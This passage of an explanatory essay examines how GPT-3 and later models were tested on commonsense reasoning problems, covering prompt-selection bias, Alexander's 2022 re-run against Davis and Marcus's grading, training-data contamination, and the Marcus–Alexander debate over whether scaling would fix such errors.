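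A longer test doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model guesses at random on 20 questions with two options each. With one prompt, it has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the tester tries 30 prompts and reports the best score, the chance rises to about 47%. To avoid this, the tester can choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on a new set. The advice to put commas in numbers does well by this standard, because Brockman tried it on thousands of sums, and a guess at a large total is almost never right.

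### A tester who knows the answer

Someone who knows the right answer can also steer the model toward it without meaning to. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum post about casual experiments with the model, warns that people easily fool themselves this way. GPT-3 works like autocomplete, so it feels natural to undo a dull completion, try again, or trim off the part that went wrong. Randomness is on by default, so a user who keeps retrying will eventually get something good.

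In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) agreed with much of Gwern's case and wrote that prompting tends to "vastly underestimate" what a model can do, because predicting text includes predicting the mistakes its writer would make. But nost objected that a person who improves a prompt draws on their own knowledge of the language and the task, so the test measures the person and the model together. nost still accepted that a prompt that works on every variation of a task is good evidence that the model can do it.

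The same post suggests testing models more like mice, which are given food at the end of a maze as a reason to show what they can do. The equivalent for a language model is some extra training on the task, so that it no longer has to infer what the task is. In a later note, nost pointed to prompt tuning, in which a training procedure, rather than a person, finds the prompt. This removes the tester's hints but requires questions with known answers, so it wouldn't help the user Marcus and Davis had in mind, who has a single question and doesn't know the answer.

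### When failures count against a model

No list of failures can refute the claim that some prompt works, because there are always more prompts to try. Taken strictly, Gwern's rule would mean that no negative result could count against GPT-3.

Failures can still make the claim unlikely. Suppose a model with a certain ability would answer half of all sensible prompts correctly. Ten independent failures in a row would then happen about one time in a thousand, so they would be good reason to think the ability was missing. If the prompts were so poor that even an able model would nearly always fail, the same failures would be very weak evidence.

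Gwern himself concluded from failures that GPT-3 couldn't do certain things. On parity, GPT-3 gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, which is better evidence than a wrong completion because it rules out unlucky sampling. Changing any one digit changes the parity, so a model that ignores even one digit does no better than chance.

An answer in the forum thread *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task?* reports the same result with spaces between the digits, which were meant to avoid the tokenization problem. GPT-3 mostly copied the previous line. The thread's opening question asks for a 1 when the number of ones is even, but all seven of its examples follow the opposite rule. A model could still learn from the examples alone, since they agree with one another, but anyone who pasted in the whole question would give it contradictory instructions.

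According to a later update to the answer, GPT-3 might manage parity by "somewhat cheating", with a prompt that wrote out the steps. So the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that GPT-3 couldn't work out parity from examples and answer in one step, not that it couldn't follow a procedure supplied in the prompt.

Gwern's prediction about rhyme went further: he predicted that no prompt, even one nobody had tried yet, would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. Some users thought they had found a prompt that proved him wrong, but GPT-3 had only memorised common rhymes, and it failed when they asked for new ones or chose the words themselves. Gwern also tried spelling words phonetically, without success.

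In both cases he had an explanation for the failure and had tried to fix the most likely other causes. The nearest equivalent among the 157 tests is the problem about an astronaut watching an eclipse from the Moon. GPT-3 failed all eight runs in 2020, and a newer model failed all four versions when Davis and Marcus retried them in 2022. That is fairly strong evidence of a real weakness, although neither set of tests includes a prompt that led the model through the geometry step by step.

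### Alexander's re-run in 2022

Whether GPT-3 could answer a question is separate from whether larger models would stop making the same kinds of errors. In June 2022, Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that they would. He had bet a reader that image generators would soon stop making certain silly mistakes, and he cited language models as a precedent. He described a cycle in which a critic, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model solves them within a year or two, and the critic moves on to slightly harder tasks.

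Alexander ran the old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine that GPT-2 had failed, the newer version got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were graded. Of the six published examples that GPT-3 had failed in August 2020, it got four clearly right. Alexander gave half credit for the lawyer example, in which the lawyer still wore the bathing suit but now knew that it wasn't normal court attire, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

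Davis and Marcus responded by running 80 of their old tests, including the six, on the newer model. The two sets of results follow.

| Example | Alexander | Davis and Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Right: you take a sip to check the taste | Flawed: it won't taste great but will probably be fine |
| Dining table | Right: remove the table's legs | Success: turn the table sideways |
| Lawyer's bathing suit | Half credit: wear it and apologise | Failure: wear it, which the court may allow in hot weather |
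| Dry cleaner | Right | Success |
| Janet and Penny | Wrong: "He will like a bottom" | One failure and one success, on two versions |
| Lemonade and cigarette | Right: the ash made it more bitter | Success: the ash got into it |

The two sides differ partly in how they graded the completions. The two completions about the lawyer began almost identically, but Alexander gave his half credit, while Davis and Marcus failed theirs, partly because of the remark about hot weather.

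Across all 80 tests, Davis and Marcus counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed completions. They called the 50% success rate only a slight improvement on the 45% from 2020. They agreed that the newer model gave far fewer bizarre answers and stuck to the subject better. But it had got worse at some problems, such as counting the frogs on the log, where it gave five and the older model had correctly given seven.

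The small rise in the total probably understates the improvement. The 2020 figure combines two settings, at which GPT-3 succeeded on 59% and 31% of runs. The 2022 tests used a temperature of 0.7, as did the 2020 runs with the 31% success rate, so the closer comparison is between 31% and 50%. The grading was also stricter in 2022. Marcus and Davis didn't count repetition against the model in 2020, but in 2022 they marked a completion as flawed because it repeated a sensible sentence about a theatre seat.

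However, their criticism of Alexander's method is sound. He tested only prompts that the earlier models had failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. A model whose answers vary from run to run will also appear to improve on such a test, since some failures will turn into successes on a second try. The original GPT-3 had already solved the dining table and lemonade problems at the other setting in 2020. A fair baseline for Alexander's score of 4.5 is therefore about two out of six, rather than zero.

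### Why the re-run is weak evidence about size

The remaining improvement may not have come from size. *My Bet* calls the new model bigger but doesn't give its number of parameters, and OpenAI had also added instruction tuning. The tuning matters for the dry cleaner question because a model with it will usually try to answer, while a base model may not.

Many of the 2022 completions read like replies to someone who wants advice. In one story, a restaurant has forgotten to bring a spoon for the soup, and the model tells the customer to ask the waiter for one. This fits Gwern's view that the older model often hadn't treated the prompt as a problem to solve. But the further training may also have improved the model's reasoning, and the re-run can't separate the two effects.

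Even a comparison between base models of different sizes would have a similar problem. As nost pointed out, bigger models get better both at guessing what the tester wants and at doing it, and people tend to credit the whole gain to being better at the task itself. A cleaner test would give models of several sizes the same training and make the task equally clear to all.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is another possible cause. The six examples had been public for nearly two years, and Marcus noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could rule contamination out. Alexander tried a similar problem alongside each of the old GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, but he doesn't mention doing the same for the six later examples.

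### The argument over scale

Marcus conceded that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but he denied that this was progress on what he saw as the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world. Newer systems matched patterns better because they had seen more examples of how people use words, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He cared about whether testers could keep finding errors of the same general kinds, not whether models still failed on the particular sentences that he and Davis had used.

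Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made GPT-3 much better at some standard problems. As a new example, Davis added the phrase to a question about when Sally's dead cow would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, and gave that as its answer. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, changing "the cow" to "Sally's cow" in the same question led GPT-3 to reason instead about a cow's need for food, water and air.

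Marcus also offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4. If it was basically the same design with more data, and OpenAI gave Marcus and Davis unrestricted access, they would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed.

He disagreed about what such failures prove. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called "irresponsible". On those figures, a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain reasoned badly, and one 1,000 times smaller reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a system the size of the brain would fail.

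Alexander also doubted that a mind simply has or lacks a model of the world. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. If these were the 15 questions in his earlier post, the gap was only one and a half answers. He believed people build logical reasoning from simpler kinds of pattern matching. He thought a large enough network might do the same, though he put the odds of this close to even.

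The argument works against treating GPT-3's errors as a permanent limit. It doesn't show that scaling would remove them, because improvement from one model to the next can slow or stop. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had never claimed to have proof. He saw the failures as evidence that researchers should look at alternatives, given how much money had already gone into scaling.

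By this point the two men differed mainly in their probabilities. Marcus put the chance that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander's forecasts implied 60%. Marcus put the chance that it would need built-in symbolic reasoning of the kind he favoured at 80%, compared with 34% for Alexander. Marcus accepted bets on both questions. He also said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3 but bigger could take in whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

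*Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* contains another forecast directly relevant to the six examples. Alexander gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make "few or no embarrassing errors" on practical reasoning problems.

### GPT-4 and after

In 2023, the forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had correctly answered all 15 problems in Alexander's post, including the six. The poster first told the model to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, then graded the answers, so the conditions differed somewhat from those of 2020. Still, GPT-4's correct answers included the bathing suit problem and the Janet and Penny problem, which the earlier model had at least partly failed in Alexander's test.

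One reader strongly suspected that OpenAI had put Marcus's questions into the training data and suggested rewording them. Another had already reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third argued that contamination would hardly help, since the relevant web pages contained GPT-3's wrong answers and no better ones, though Marcus and Davis had included their own solutions to the dining table problem in their list of tests, and *My Bet* printed several correct completions. The reworded problems are better evidence, but there were only a few.

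In the same thread, a reader quotes Marcus's complaint about GPT-4, that nobody could anticipate "which problems it will work on and which it will not". He had said something similar about GPT-2. Because the complaint is about reliability, a perfect score on 15 old questions doesn't answer it. Marcus had also caught GPT-4 making mistakes about the third word or letter of a sentence. Some readers blamed the way the software splits text into tokens, much as Gwern had when explaining GPT-3's problems with rhyme.

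By February 2025, Marcus's Twitter profile said that he had "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". A participant in the forum discussion *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* replied that it would run out at some point but clearly hadn't yet. According to the discussion, newer "reasoning" models, which can check their own work, also do much better on the disputed tasks. Because these are language models with a good deal of extra reinforcement learning (training by reward), their success counts against the view that language models can't do such tasks, but it doesn't test the effect of scale alone.

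A right answer on one try also doesn't show how reliable a model is. To use invented numbers, a model might answer 95 of 100 easy questions correctly on the first try, but only 80 correctly on all five tries with different wordings.

If its errors always fell on the same five questions, both scores would be 95. The gap means that the model gets at least 15 questions right only some of the time. Gwern's point about single failures and Marcus and Davis's point about trusting a single answer both apply to those questions. Whether such a model met Alexander's forecast of "few or no embarrassing errors" would depend on which score one used.
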